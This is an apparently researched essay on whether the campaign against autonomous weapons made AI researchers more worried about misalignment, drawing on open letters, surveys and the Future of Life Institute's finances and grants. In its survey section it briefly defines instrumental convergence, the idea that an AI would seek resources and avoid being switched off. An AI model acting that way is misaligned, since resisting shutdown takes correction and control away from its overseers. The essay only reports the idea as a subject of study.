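Between 2015 and 2025, AI researchers could sign at least six well-known statements on weapons or the risks of advanced AI, five of them organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In *Activism by the AI Community*, Haydn Belfield (2020) reported over 8,000 signatures on the January 2015 letter on research priorities, and 4,500 from AI and robotics researchers on the July 2015 letter against autonomous weapons. Including members of the public, the July letter had over 20,000 signatures by early 2017, according to Ariel Conn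 (2017) in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*. In July 2018, FLI announced that 2,400 individuals and over 160 organisations had pledged not to take part in making or using lethal autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2018). It later counted over 3,000 individuals and nearly 240 organisations.

The other three statements concern advanced AI. In FLI's pause letter of March 2023, over 30,000 people asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. About 350 people signed it at first. In October 2025 FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.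 More than 100,000 people have signed this statement.

Almost anyone could sign most of these statements, so the totals are a poor measure of what AI researchers think. Individual names are more useful, and the table shows which of five statements six prominent people signed. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared computing's Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. Bengio, Hassabis, Musk and Russell also signed the 2018 pledge.

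| | Research priorities, January 2015 | Weapons, July 2015 | Pause, March 2023 | Extinction, May 2023 | Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Elon Musk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yann LeCun | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

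All six signed a letter about safe AI in January, six months before the weapons letter, so none of them clearly became concerned about AI risk through weapons. Russell and Musk had already warned about advanced AI in 2014. Hassabis had founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, who said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. It is more plausible that the weapons campaign led Bengio and Hinton to worry about catastrophic risk, because the January letter was vague enough to sign without worrying about extinction, and neither spoke of that danger with much urgency until 2023.

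Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the weapons letter, then the pause letter, then the superintelligence statement. But he had already told an Australian newspaper in March 2015, four months before the weapons letter, that computers were going to take over from people.

LeCun, by contrast, opposed autonomous weapons in 2015 and has since become perhaps the best-known critic of the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. His name appeared on the pause letter by mistake, and he publicly denied signing it. So a researcher can support the weapons campaign for years without becoming more worried about extinction.

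No one seems to have published a systematic count of how many signatories of the weapons letter later signed a statement on catastrophic risk. Even if all 350 early signatories of the extinction statement had also signed the weapons letter, they would make up less than 8 per cent of its 4,500 researchers. This is only weak evidence against the supporters' view, because the statement's organisers approached well-known people and probably never contacted most of the 4,500.

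Someone could match the names by computer, but would also need a comparison group, such as people who published at the same conferences in 2014 and did not sign the weapons letter. If 10 per cent of the weapons signatories later signed the pause letter, that would be notable only if a smaller share of the comparison group, such as 2 per cent, did so.

### How signatories explain themselves

Toby Walsh, who led the weapons letter, comes closest to confirming the supporters' claim. He told Conn that one reason he "got involved in these discussions" about AI principles was the arms race already happening among militaries. But he was worried about "stupid AI" that cannot tell soldiers from civilians and that terrorists can hack, while people who worry about misalignment mostly fear AI that is too capable. His concern about weapons helped bring him into meetings where others discussed superintelligence,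 but nothing in his account suggests that he came to share their worry there.

When Conn also asked Bengio about an AI arms race, he replied that he had signed the weapons letter, which "says it all". His reasons a year later were still about weapons. He told The Guardian that the 2018 pledge might shame companies out of building them, as had happened with landmines. The pledge, quoted in Common Dreams (2018), warned of an arms race that the world lacks the "technical tools and global governance systems to manage". Thinking hard about that warning might well have led a signatory to worry about governing advanced AI, but Bengio has explained his own change of mind differently. He had known the arguments about losing control of AI for years, and has said that he took them seriously only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when he began to think about the future of his children and grandson.

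Hinton gave a similar account when he left Google in May 2023. He said he had thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that the newest language models had changed his mind. In the same interviews, he warned about robot soldiers as a separate danger.

These accounts may be incomplete, because people remember a dramatic event like the release of ChatGPT better than a gradual influence, and neither man was trying to measure how the weapons letter had affected him. Still, if the letter had been an important step for them, at least one would probably have mentioned it.

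### The vote at Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, to find out which AI principles researchers could agree on. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the method. Staff collected existing proposals, merged them into a list and surveyed the attendees before they arrived. Small groups then rewrote the principles, sometimes into several competing versions, and everyone voted on each version. FLI kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

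The principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons was the most popular of the 23, but *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about* gives no percentage. Every principle had to meet a threshold of 90 per cent, so the most popular led the least popular by at most ten points. The ranking therefore shows little difference in enthusiasm.

The 90 per cent threshold gives the firmest evidence in the public record of the overlap between concern about autonomous weapons and concern about misalignment. Another of the 23 principles, on misalignment, held that highly autonomous systems should have goals that people can be sure "align with human values". If at least 90 per cent supported each principle, at most 20 per cent failed to support at least one of them, so at least 80 per cent supported both.

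But the people at the Asilomar conference were a poor sample of AI researchers. FLI had invited them, and many did not work on AI. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) describes a car shared from the airport by two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, a UN chemical weapons inspector and the blogger himself, who protested that he was unqualified to attend. The attendees were also likely to care more than other AI researchers about both drones and superintelligence, since they had accepted an invitation to discuss them.

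A researcher could also support both principles without worrying much about both dangers. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the principles, said he "fervently" hoped that there would be no arms race in autonomous weapons. But he considered it a distraction to suggest that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, and was much more worried about terrorists using AI and about people losing their jobs. He saw these near-term dangers as a reason to pay less attention to superhuman AI.

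Other researchers worried about both autonomous weapons and catastrophic risk from AI, but they already had reasons to. Anca Dragan of Berkeley called a weapons race "the equivalent of very cheap and easily accessible nuclear weapons", and talked with equal concern about machines that optimise whatever people tell them to do. She was already helping to lead the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Russell founded to work on misalignment. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who expected an AI arms race to end in an existential catastrophe, ran a computer security laboratory and had written about the dangers of superintelligence for years.

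### Opposition to weapons and support for safety research

A survey of the whole field is better evidence than a vote among invited guests. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents were less senior than non-respondents, and more of them worked at universities (80 per cent against 68). Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying bias, although people with strong views on the ethics of AI may have been more likely to reply.

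Each respondent saw only some of the questions. Of the 306 asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 58 per cent strongly opposed researchers in their country developing them for its military, 16 per cent somewhat opposed it, and 7 per cent were in favour. Opposition did not extend to all military work. Opinion on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies was divided, and respondents on average slightly favoured work on military logistics.

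Of the 284 respondents who answered a question about AI safety research, 68 per cent thought it should have a higher priority than it did. Zhang and colleagues defined such research broadly, as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operators intend, so a respondent could want more of it simply out of concern about self-driving car crashes. When respondents rated the importance of thirteen problems from 0 to 3, treaties on autonomous weapons scored 2.47 and keeping AI aligned with human values scored 2.35, a gap too small to mean much.

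Most researchers opposed the weapons (74 per cent) and most wanted more safety research (68 per cent), but these figures don't show how many held both views. If both groups of respondents were typical of the field, the share holding both could be anywhere from 42 to 68 per cent. It would be about 50 per cent if the two views were unrelated, and the supporters' claim requires a figure well above that.

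Zhang and colleagues did not publish this figure, but they did compare views on weapons with views on Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. Each step towards stronger opposition to weapons work was associated with about half a point more support for the withdrawal, on a five-point scale. They could presumably make the same comparison for safety research, if enough people saw both questions. Outsiders cannot, because the researchers promised respondents privacy and have not released individual answers.

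The table averages their answers by the region where they took their first degree, which gives a rough hint. On weapons, −2 means strong opposition to the work and 2 means strong support. On alignment, 3 means that managing the problem is very important.

| First degree in | View of work on autonomous weapons | Importance of aligning AI with human values |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | −1.46 | 2.23 |
| North America | −1.30 | 2.18 |
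| Asia | −1.13 | 2.51 |

Researchers educated in Asia were the least opposed to weapons work and the most concerned about alignment. This does not support the idea that opposing weapons led people to worry about alignment, since one might then expect the regions most opposed to weapons to rate alignment highest. The evidence is weak, though, because only 36 to 55 people from each region rated alignment, and the two views could be related in the opposite way among individuals within each region.

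### Surveys over time

If the campaign made researchers more worried about advanced AI, their survey answers should have shifted after 2015. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that 68 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority, compared with the 47 per cent they reported for a 2016 survey by the research group AI Impacts. They warned that the difference may come partly from the definitions, because the 2016 survey gave research on existential risk as an example of safety research and theirs did not. But AI Impacts largely repeated its 2016 questions in 2022 and found 69 per cent, so much of the rise is probably real.

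That rise came during the busiest years of the weapons campaign, but rapid progress in deep learning could also explain it. So could news reports from those years about racist errors in facial recognition and the first deaths involving self-driving cars.

In the same surveys, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the last of which had 2,778 respondents. The typical researcher does not seem to have become more worried about extinction while FLI was campaigning against autonomous weapons, though the campaign may have affected a minority, and the median might have fallen without it.

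The 2023 survey, the largest of AI researchers, also listed worrying scenarios such as false information, mass manipulation and an AI whose makers set its goals wrongly. None was specifically about autonomous weapons, so the survey cannot show whether researchers who worry about such weapons also worry about catastrophic risk.

In a smaller study published in 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their reactions to arguments for AI safety. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field did not study weapons, and experts who are already concerned may read more about these ideas. But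 if familiarity does lead to concern, explaining misalignment directly may persuade more researchers than introducing it through drones.

### Learning to organise

AI researchers may have learned how to act together from the debate over autonomous weapons, even if it did not change their beliefs about misalignment. Belfield, who works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 "a key moment of epistemic community formation". An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and a political aim, such as the nuclear scientists and strategists who influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

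His best examples are from 2018. In April that year, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because they feared that its new centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not work on them. That month, over 3,000 Google employees also signed a letter against Project Maven, and two months later the company gave up the contract.

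In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59 per cent of researchers supported that decision and 9 per cent opposed it. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to research autonomous weapons, 31 per cent of everyone who saw the weapons question said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly. These answers were about a hypothetical case, and were given a year after the well-known success of the Maven protest. Of the thousands who signed the Maven letter, reporters found only about a dozen who had resigned.

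Employees soon used the same methods for other causes. Google staff wrote another open letter against a censored search engine for China, and in November 2018 about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment. Workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce objected to contracts with the American immigration and border agencies. Belfield attributes the successes to a close-knit culture, in which researchers attended the same few conferences, and to a shortage of skilled people, which made employers afraid of losing them. Beginners in AI could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Both conditions would have existed without a weapons campaign, and they help explain the protests about other issues.

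He expected researchers to lose some of this power if universities trained enough new ones to meet demand. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, which would fit that forecast, though the company had other reasons, including competition for military contracts.

Little of this organising passed into work on catastrophic risk. Meredith Whittaker, one of the best-known organisers at Google in 2018, has since dismissed warnings about runaway superintelligence as a distraction from what AI companies are doing now. Laura Nolan, an engineer who left Google over Maven, went on to campaign against autonomous weapons. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter demanding the right to warn the public about dangers including human extinction. They may have learned from Google's example, but they were different people from the Maven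 protesters, and most came from OpenAI, which had played no part in that protest.

Continuity is easiest to see at FLI, which gathered names for the weapons letter, the 2018 pledge and the pause letter in much the same way, and surely became better at it. But FLI had first used the method in January 2015 for a letter on AI safety, so the weapons campaign gave it more practice with a technique it already had.

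### Why the order of signing proves little

Even if a careful count found many people who signed about weapons first and about catastrophic risk later, that order would reflect when organisers published their letters at least as much as when signatories changed their minds. People who signed both but missed the January 2015 letter could only have signed in that order, because the other prominent statements on advanced AI did not exist until 2023.

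A general unease about AI could also explain both signatures. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, men gave lower ratings than other respondents to nearly every problem listed, from hiring bias to cyber attacks. Such a broad difference suggests that some people are more worried about AI in general.

Organisers strengthen the pattern by asking the same people again. FLI had the names of everyone who signed in 2015 and good reason to write to them in 2023, so they were more likely to see the later letter, whatever they had thought about in between. This counts as an effect of the weapons campaign if FLI could not otherwise have reached them, but adding people to a mailing list is a much smaller effect than changing their beliefs.

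Some signatories had motives unrelated to misalignment. Researchers in the Zhang survey rated their trust in the military of the country where they worked at an average of 0.83 out of 3, compared with 1.74 for the UN. Opposition to autonomous weapons may therefore reflect distrust of the military more than fear of AI. Others wanted to protect their profession. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) feared that merging military and civilian work would lead governments to censor research and restrict researchers, and would damage trust in the field. Someone with that concern might see strict controls on advanced AI as another threat to open research.

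Rapid progress in AI is the simplest explanation for the signatures of 2023. Hinton, for example, left the United States for Canada in the 1980s partly because he did not want to take money from the Pentagon, so he had objected to military AI for more than thirty years before the extinction statement. But a few months with the new language models, not this objection, led him to expect that AI would soon threaten humanity.

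## Financial records and donors' assessments

Kyle Bogosian complained in 2017 that FLI was putting too much effort into arguing against autonomous weapons. Because this is a claim about amounts, financial records are better evidence for checking it than recollections. FLI publishes annual reports and audited accounts and, as an American charity, files a public tax return every year. These documents don't list spending on the autonomous weapons campaign separately, but their totals, grants and staff lists are enough to calculate the most FLI could have spent on it and to reasonably estimate what it did spend.

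### Weapons and advanced AI in FLI's programme

| Years | Autonomous weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Open letter; one research grant | Research-priorities letter; most of the other 36 research grants |
| 2017–2018 | First *Slaughterbots* film; pledge not to build the weapons | Asilomar conference; ten research grants |
| 2021–2022 | Second *Slaughterbots* film | Lobbying on the EU's AI Act; fellowships for safety researchers |
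| 2023 | Advice to Costa Rica on a regional conference | Pause letter; Bletchley summit; grants to safety organisations |
| 2024 | Conferences in Sierra Leone and Austria; a guide for diplomats | Safety ratings of AI companies; support for a Californian safety bill |
| 2025–2026 | Support for a treaty at the CCW Review Conference | Statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence |

The 2015 grant round is the easiest part to check, because Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes the projects. Only one of the 37 is about weapons. Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 for it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*. She proposed to work out what "meaningful human control" should require and to build a public database of semi-autonomous weapons.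 Her partner, the charity Article 36, would pass her results to diplomats.

Another grant, of $180,000, paid for workshops run by the ethicist Wendell Wallach. His summary mentions autonomous weapons once, in a list that also includes driverless cars and service robots. The Future of Life Institute later put the whole round at $6.5 million in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Roff's project therefore received 2.1 per cent of the money, and counting all of Wallach's workshops as weapons work raises the share to only 4.9 per cent.

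FLI set aside $1.5 million of the round for a policy research centre led by Nick Bostrom, so the other 36 grants averaged about $140,000. Roff's grant in effect took the place of one ordinary project on another topic. Many of the proposals were good, so that project would probably have been worth funding, but the loss is too small to support much of a case against the campaign.

The summaries also contain some evidence that the two subjects helped each other. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, began his proposal with meaningful human control, which he thought would keep AI systems safe but become more limiting and expensive as they grew more capable. He wanted to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if involved. This idea is close to the centre of later work on misalignment, and he explained it by contrast with a standard that campaigners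 had made familiar, though he could have explained it without them. The campaigner Peter Asaro also won a grant, to study who should be legally liable when AI systems cause harm.

FLI's best-known work on weapons is the film *Slaughterbots*, which it released with Stuart Russell in November 2017. In it, a company executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the victim's skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students, and Russell appears at the end and says the technology is close. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats at the CCW talks in Geneva. FLI released a second film in late 2021, shortly before that year's Review Conference.

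FLI's later films and prizes moved towards other dangers. According to its *Annual Report 2023*, FLI worked with a film company that year on *Artificial Escalation*, in which American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders lose control of a crisis because AI in their nuclear command systems has made events move too fast. The next year FLI gave $70,000 in prizes for films, games and stories about superintelligence, including $20,000 for a short film called *Writing Doom*.

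The 2018 grants were all for work on advanced AI. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn 2018) announced ten of them on 25 July, one week after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its pledge against autonomous weapons. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams had asked for $47 million, so FLI could fund only about 4 per cent of the total. This is the strongest evidence for the critics in the financial record, because good safety researchers were short of money in 2018, and anything FLI spent on the pledge or the film could have gone to one of them. But gathering signatures is cheap, and the film can have cost only part of the roughly $2 million that FLI spent in 2017.

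By 2023 FLI had a professional policy team, and one of the 21 people on its staff list was responsible for autonomous weapons. That year FLI advised the Costa Rican government on a regional conference at which Latin American countries agreed to support a treaty, and governments elsewhere then held similar meetings. In 2024 its staff went to a West African conference in Freetown and to one in Vienna that drew representatives of 144 states, and they wrote a diplomats' guide to autonomous weapons. FLI's *Annual Report 2024* describes all this as a significant expansion of its military work.

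The 16 grants FLI listed for 2023 totalled $8.6 million, and none was for weapons. FAR AI, which does technical safety research, received $1.86 million. Christiano's centre received $1.4 million for a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and has since become the separate organisation METR. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists received $1.5 million to study how AI affects several global risks. The four fields FLI named were nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, cyber security, and "autonomy and lethality". If the money was divided evenly among them, about $375,000 was for weapons.

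### Spending by year and the $373 million of 2022

FLI was very small for most of the period in which people argued about its priorities. It spent $1.7 million in 2015, $2.7 million in 2016, $2.0 million in 2017, $3.0 million in 2018, $1.3 million in 2019 and $0.47 million in 2020, according to tax return figures in *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch.

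In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a volatile cryptocurrency. FLI eventually valued the gift at $665.8 million, according to the Politico article *AI apocalypse* (Bordelon 2024). FLI had started that year with $2.4 million. Its spending rose to $16.1 million in 2021. The table, based on FLI's accounts, shows the next four years in millions of dollars.

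| Year | Grants to other organisations | FLI's own programmes | Administration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 372.7 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 379.0 |
| 2023 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 16.3 |
| 2024 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 17.4 |
| 2025 | 26.7 | 17.6 | 1.9 | 46.2 |

Almost none of the $373 million that FLI recorded as given away in 2022 went to researchers or campaigners that year. Counted as ordinary spending, the sum would be more than any other funder of AI safety had given in a single year. FLI's spokesman told Bordelon that the organisation had moved the "vast majority" of Buterin's gift to other non-profits that mainly manage assets, and to a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor can recommend charitable grants later. He called the arrangement routine for a charity with so much money.

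The accounts fit this explanation. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) net assets fell from $537 million at the start of 2022 to $11.6 million at the end, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. The transfers account for $373 million of the fall. FLI also recorded a loss of $151 million on its investments, more than it had ever spent in total on its own work. Some of the transferred money probably went to two related bodies. The Lightcone Foundation, which exists to support FLI's sister organisation, the Future of Life Foundation, took in $163 million in 2022, according to Siviq, a site that compiles charity filings. The Future of Life Foundation received $25 million, according to Cause IQ, a similar service.

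Since then money has come back as FLI has needed it. In 2024 FLI recorded $21.1 million in donations, of which $21.05 million came as investments, according to its *Audited Financial Statements*. FLI's annual report put its income for the year at about $85,000 and said that the endowment had covered the rest. The 2025 audit, *Financial Statements*, names the source as the Lightcone Foundation, which provided $45.2 million, and reports that a single donor accounted for 99 per cent of FLI's income. Any calculation of the share that went to weapons work should therefore leave out the 2022 transfers. Including them would make the share look tiny and would count much of the same money twice, once when FLI transferred it and again when FLI spent it.

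### The most that the campaign can have diverted

From 2015 to 2020 FLI spent $11.1 million, of which $8.5 million went to two rounds of research grants. Adding back Roff's grant leaves about $2.7 million for weapons and everything else, including the Asilomar conference, a news service, a podcast and a campaign against nuclear weapons. Even if all of that had gone to the campaign against autonomous weapons, FLI would have spent less than $500,000 a year on it.

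This calculation assumes that the grants passed through FLI's accounts. If Musk or another donor paid some researchers directly, FLI would have had more left for other purposes. But FLI spent only $0.47 million in 2020, by which time most of the grant money had presumably been paid out, and six years at that rate would come to $2.8 million. That is close to the calculated figure, so the assumption is probably about right.

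The limit for the later years is much looser. FLI spent $37.4 million on its own programmes from 2022 to 2025. InfluenceWatch's summary of the 2021 tax return gives only a total, but if FLI's own programmes cost as much that year as in 2022, the five-year total is $42.6 million. Adding the $2.7 million from the earlier years gives about $45 million. Apart from grants such as the one to the Federation of American Scientists, FLI cannot have spent more than that on weapons between 2015 and 2025, and it certainly spent far less. The $45 million also paid for its work on European and American legislation, its ratings of AI companies, its campaign against deepfakes, and a marketing budget that tripled in 2025 to $5.8 million.

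Staff numbers give a more realistic estimate. In 2024 one of FLI's 22 listed staff was head of military AI. If programme spending was proportional to staff, about $1.9 million of the $42.6 million went to work on weapons. This is probably too low, because a film costs more than a salary, and press officers and the director of policy must have spent some time on the subject. If the work instead took the equivalent of four full-time staff, the figure is $7.7 million. Even if the whole $2.7 million from the earlier years also went to weapons, FLI's total for eleven years would be between $4.7 million and $10.4 million, or 4 to 9 per cent of the $113 million it spent, excluding the 2022 transfers.

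A second estimate for 2024 falls inside this range. FLI spent $5.3 million on policy that year, and its annual report describes the work under four headings: civilian AI governance, the ratings of AI companies, military AI and deepfakes. If each received an equal share, military AI would have received $1.3 million. One staff member would be equivalent to $0.4 million and four to $1.6 million.

These sums were small compared with what Open Philanthropy was already giving to AI safety. Its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was about three times the highest plausible figure for eleven years of FLI's weapons work. That year, its grants to OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute together came to about 17 times FLI's total spending. In 2016 it gave $5.6 million to help start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley, and in early 2025 it offered about $40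 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals.

Open Philanthropy also gave $55 million in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that advises on AI and national security. That was more than five times the highest estimate of FLI's spending on weapons work. If funders worried about misalignment should avoid paying for work on military questions, Open Philanthropy broke that rule by much more than FLI did. It presumably thought, like Anthony Aguirre, that people who understand AI and armed forces would be useful later, but it paid for researchers and advice to officials rather than a public campaign.

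These figures cover FLI alone. The Stop Killer Robots coalition started two years before FLI's letter, and its members are mostly charities that work on disarmament, human rights and humanitarian aid. Their budgets provide little evidence of diversion, because the usual donors to such work had shown no interest in misalignment. Without the coalition, its money would more likely have gone to campaigns against cluster munitions or explosive weapons in cities than to research on AI. The diversion complaint therefore applies to FLI, which had supporters who cared about both subjects, and hardly at all to the wider campaign.

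Nuclear weapons are more likely than autonomous weapons to have drawn FLI away from AI. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* lists FLI's plans for 2016, which included $100,000 for a campaign to persuade universities and cities not to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, $150,000 for news staff, at least $150,000 for another conference on AI safety and $20,000 for travel to AI conferences. Autonomous weapons are not on the list, although the open letter about them had appeared only months earlier. In 2023 FLI committed millions of dollars over three years to research on the effects of nuclear war. Critics of the autonomous weapons campaign have rarely objected to this, perhaps because effective altruists had long accepted nuclear war as a catastrophic risk.

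Financial records don't show the time given by people FLI did not pay, such as the professors who wrote letters, spoke to diplomats and appeared in films. Russell's time was probably worth more to the study of misalignment than the $137,000 that went to Roff. But he founded his Berkeley centre in 2016, between the letter and the first film, and published a book on misalignment in 2019. There is little sign that he neglected this work for the weapons campaign.

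The same reasoning applies to paid staff. Someone who can help a foreign ministry organise a conference on arms control would probably not have become an alignment researcher. FLI could have spent the same salary on someone else, but after 2021 it had the money to hire both.

### Whether the donors would have paid for alignment instead

The money FLI spent campaigning against autonomous weapons was a loss to misalignment work only if it would otherwise have gone there. Whether that is true varies by donor.

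Musk's gift was for AI safety research and came before the weapons letter, so Roff's grant is the only part of the gift that could have displaced other safety research.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the 2015 round so that FLI could fund more of the good proposals. It gave FLI $100,000 for general costs in 2016, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists a further $626,000 between 2017 and 2020. FLI could choose how to use these grants. In 2020, Open Philanthropy's $176,000 was more than a third of FLI's income, so if FLI's weapons work diverted any donor's money that year, some of that money was Open Philanthropy's.

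In 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff thought that if they gave nothing, other donors would fairly probably fill the gap. They expected those donors to have "similar values and priorities", for instance because they belonged to the effective altruism community. This supports the critics, because FLI's smaller donors in those years might well have given to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute if FLI had not asked them. But any damage was limited, because FLI's total income in 2020 was $482,000.

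Buterin has provided nearly all of FLI's money since 2021. According to Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, his gift had no conditions and he has no role in FLI's decisions. In November 2023 he wrote that AI could become the planet's new apex species and might end humanity, so he clearly cares about misalignment. The month he gave to FLI, he also gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute more than $4 million directly. He might therefore have given more to alignment if FLI had not existed. But his gift to FLI came from Shiba Inu coins he had received unasked only days earlier. He was giving them away quickly, including to medical relief in India, so it is hard to say where FLI's portion would have gone.

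After the gift, FLI no longer had to cut safety grants to fund its weapons work. It had hundreds of millions of dollars in related funds, spent about $17 million a year, and could have spent more on both. The limits on its safety grants in 2023 and 2024 were presumably how many good recipients its staff could find and how long the founders wanted the endowment to last. Critics can reasonably argue that FLI should have given more to alignment, but that objection would be just as strong if it had never campaigned against autonomous weapons.

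Jaan Tallinn, an FLI founder and board member who made his fortune with Skype, did move money away from research on misalignment, but because of the speed of progress in AI, not because of anything to do with weapons. He said in late 2023 that he had supported technical safety research for about a decade, and that it was becoming clear the research would not be ready in time. He intended to concentrate on regulation and perhaps on hiring lobbyists.

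The weapons campaign may also have brought in money. Famous signatures and a widely watched film made FLI better known, which may have led some people to donate. FLI counted 1,500 donations between its founding and December 2022, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Future of Life Institute*, but most were evidently small. Apart from transfers from the endowment, FLI's income was about $625,000 in 2023, and one person gave $600,000 of it. If the campaign attracted many new supporters, they did not give FLI much.

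### How assessors judged the work

Several professional and amateur charity evaluators have considered FLI or its weapons work. Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment came first. It does not mention autonomous weapons, but its doubts about FLI's nuclear campaign apply quite well to the work on autonomous weapons. Open Philanthropy's staff admired FLI's work on AI safety, where well-regarded AI researchers could give an unfamiliar worry some credibility, but they were not sure that credibility was what other subjects needed. They also doubted that stigmatising nuclear weapons through divestment would change government policy much.

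Aguirre's case for a ban on autonomous weapons also relied on shame influencing policy. FLI was in a better position on this issue than on nuclear warheads, because AI researchers have expertise in autonomous weapons. But the CCW talks give some support to Open Philanthropy's doubt that shame influences policy. By 2018 thousands of researchers had condemned autonomous weapons, and the United States and Russia were no closer to giving them up.

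Open Philanthropy nevertheless accepted one form of the practice-case argument. Its staff were willing to pay $100,000 because they thought small wins on nuclear weapons might put FLI in a better position to campaign on a larger scale later, and because they would learn whether FLI could work on policy at all. This version of the argument is modest and sensible, since the campaign is a cheap test of an organisation and the plan is to stop if the test fails. FLI's supporters have seldom said what result would persuade them that the weapons campaign was not working.

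Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reviewed the year's AI safety research every December to advise other donors, was more sceptical. In the 2018 review, Larks doubted that working on near-term issues gives people influence over later policy on advanced AI. Many organisations were arguing at the time that it does, about self-driving cars and unemployment as well as weapons. This argument is convenient for anyone who already wants to work on those issues, so donors had good reason to ask for evidence.

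How much Larks's doubt matters in practice depends on what else a donor could fund. Suppose a dollar given directly to safety research does one unit of good, and a dollar spent on weapons work does half a unit through later influence. The weapons work still helps, but a donor who cares only about misalignment should not fund it. In 2018, when FLI's applicants wanted $45 million more than FLI could give them, good direct uses for the money were easy to find. Defenders of the weapons work therefore needed to show that it was better than the research it displaced, but they usually argued only that it was useful.

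FLI's growth gives Larks some support. Its influence on policy for advanced AI grew quickly from 2021, when it began lobbying on the EU's AI Act and received Buterin's money. With that money FLI could pay specialists in Brussels and Washington, and by 2023 it was spending $180,000 a year on lobbying Congress about AI safety alone. The experience of 2015 to 2020 may have made those specialists more effective, but a rich organisation with famous scientists on its board could probably have got the same meetings without having worked on weapons.

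In June 2021 Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, published what he described as shallow evaluations of organisations that work on the long-term future, including FLI. He assessed FLI's value as an organisation, not how autonomous weapons compare with misalignment as a cause. Buterin had made his gift the month before, but its size became public only in 2023, through a little-noticed filing to the EU. An outside evaluator in mid-2021 would have seen a charity with an income of about half a million dollars. A judgement about whether that charity deserved another donation is of little use in assessing the one that spent $46 million in 2025.

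Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, concluded in a 2022 report that autonomous weapons and military AI were neglected as a cause. The standard test of effective altruism counts neglect in a cause's favour, so this finding supports the weapons work. It also contradicts the simplest version of the complaint, that money spent on weapons was wasted on a fashionable subject. FLI's accounts make the finding plausible, since FLI is one of the few wealthy organisations active on the issue and probably spent at most about $1.6 million on it in 2024.

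Founders Pledge advised donors to support confidence-building measures rather than a ban. These measures stop short of a treaty but make accidental war less likely. Examples include hotlines and rules about notifying a rival before a military exercise. The usual model is a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their warships at sea. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military machines. It would allow both sides to keep the weapons, and would set rules for signaling that a drone was autonomous and for responding if one went wrong.

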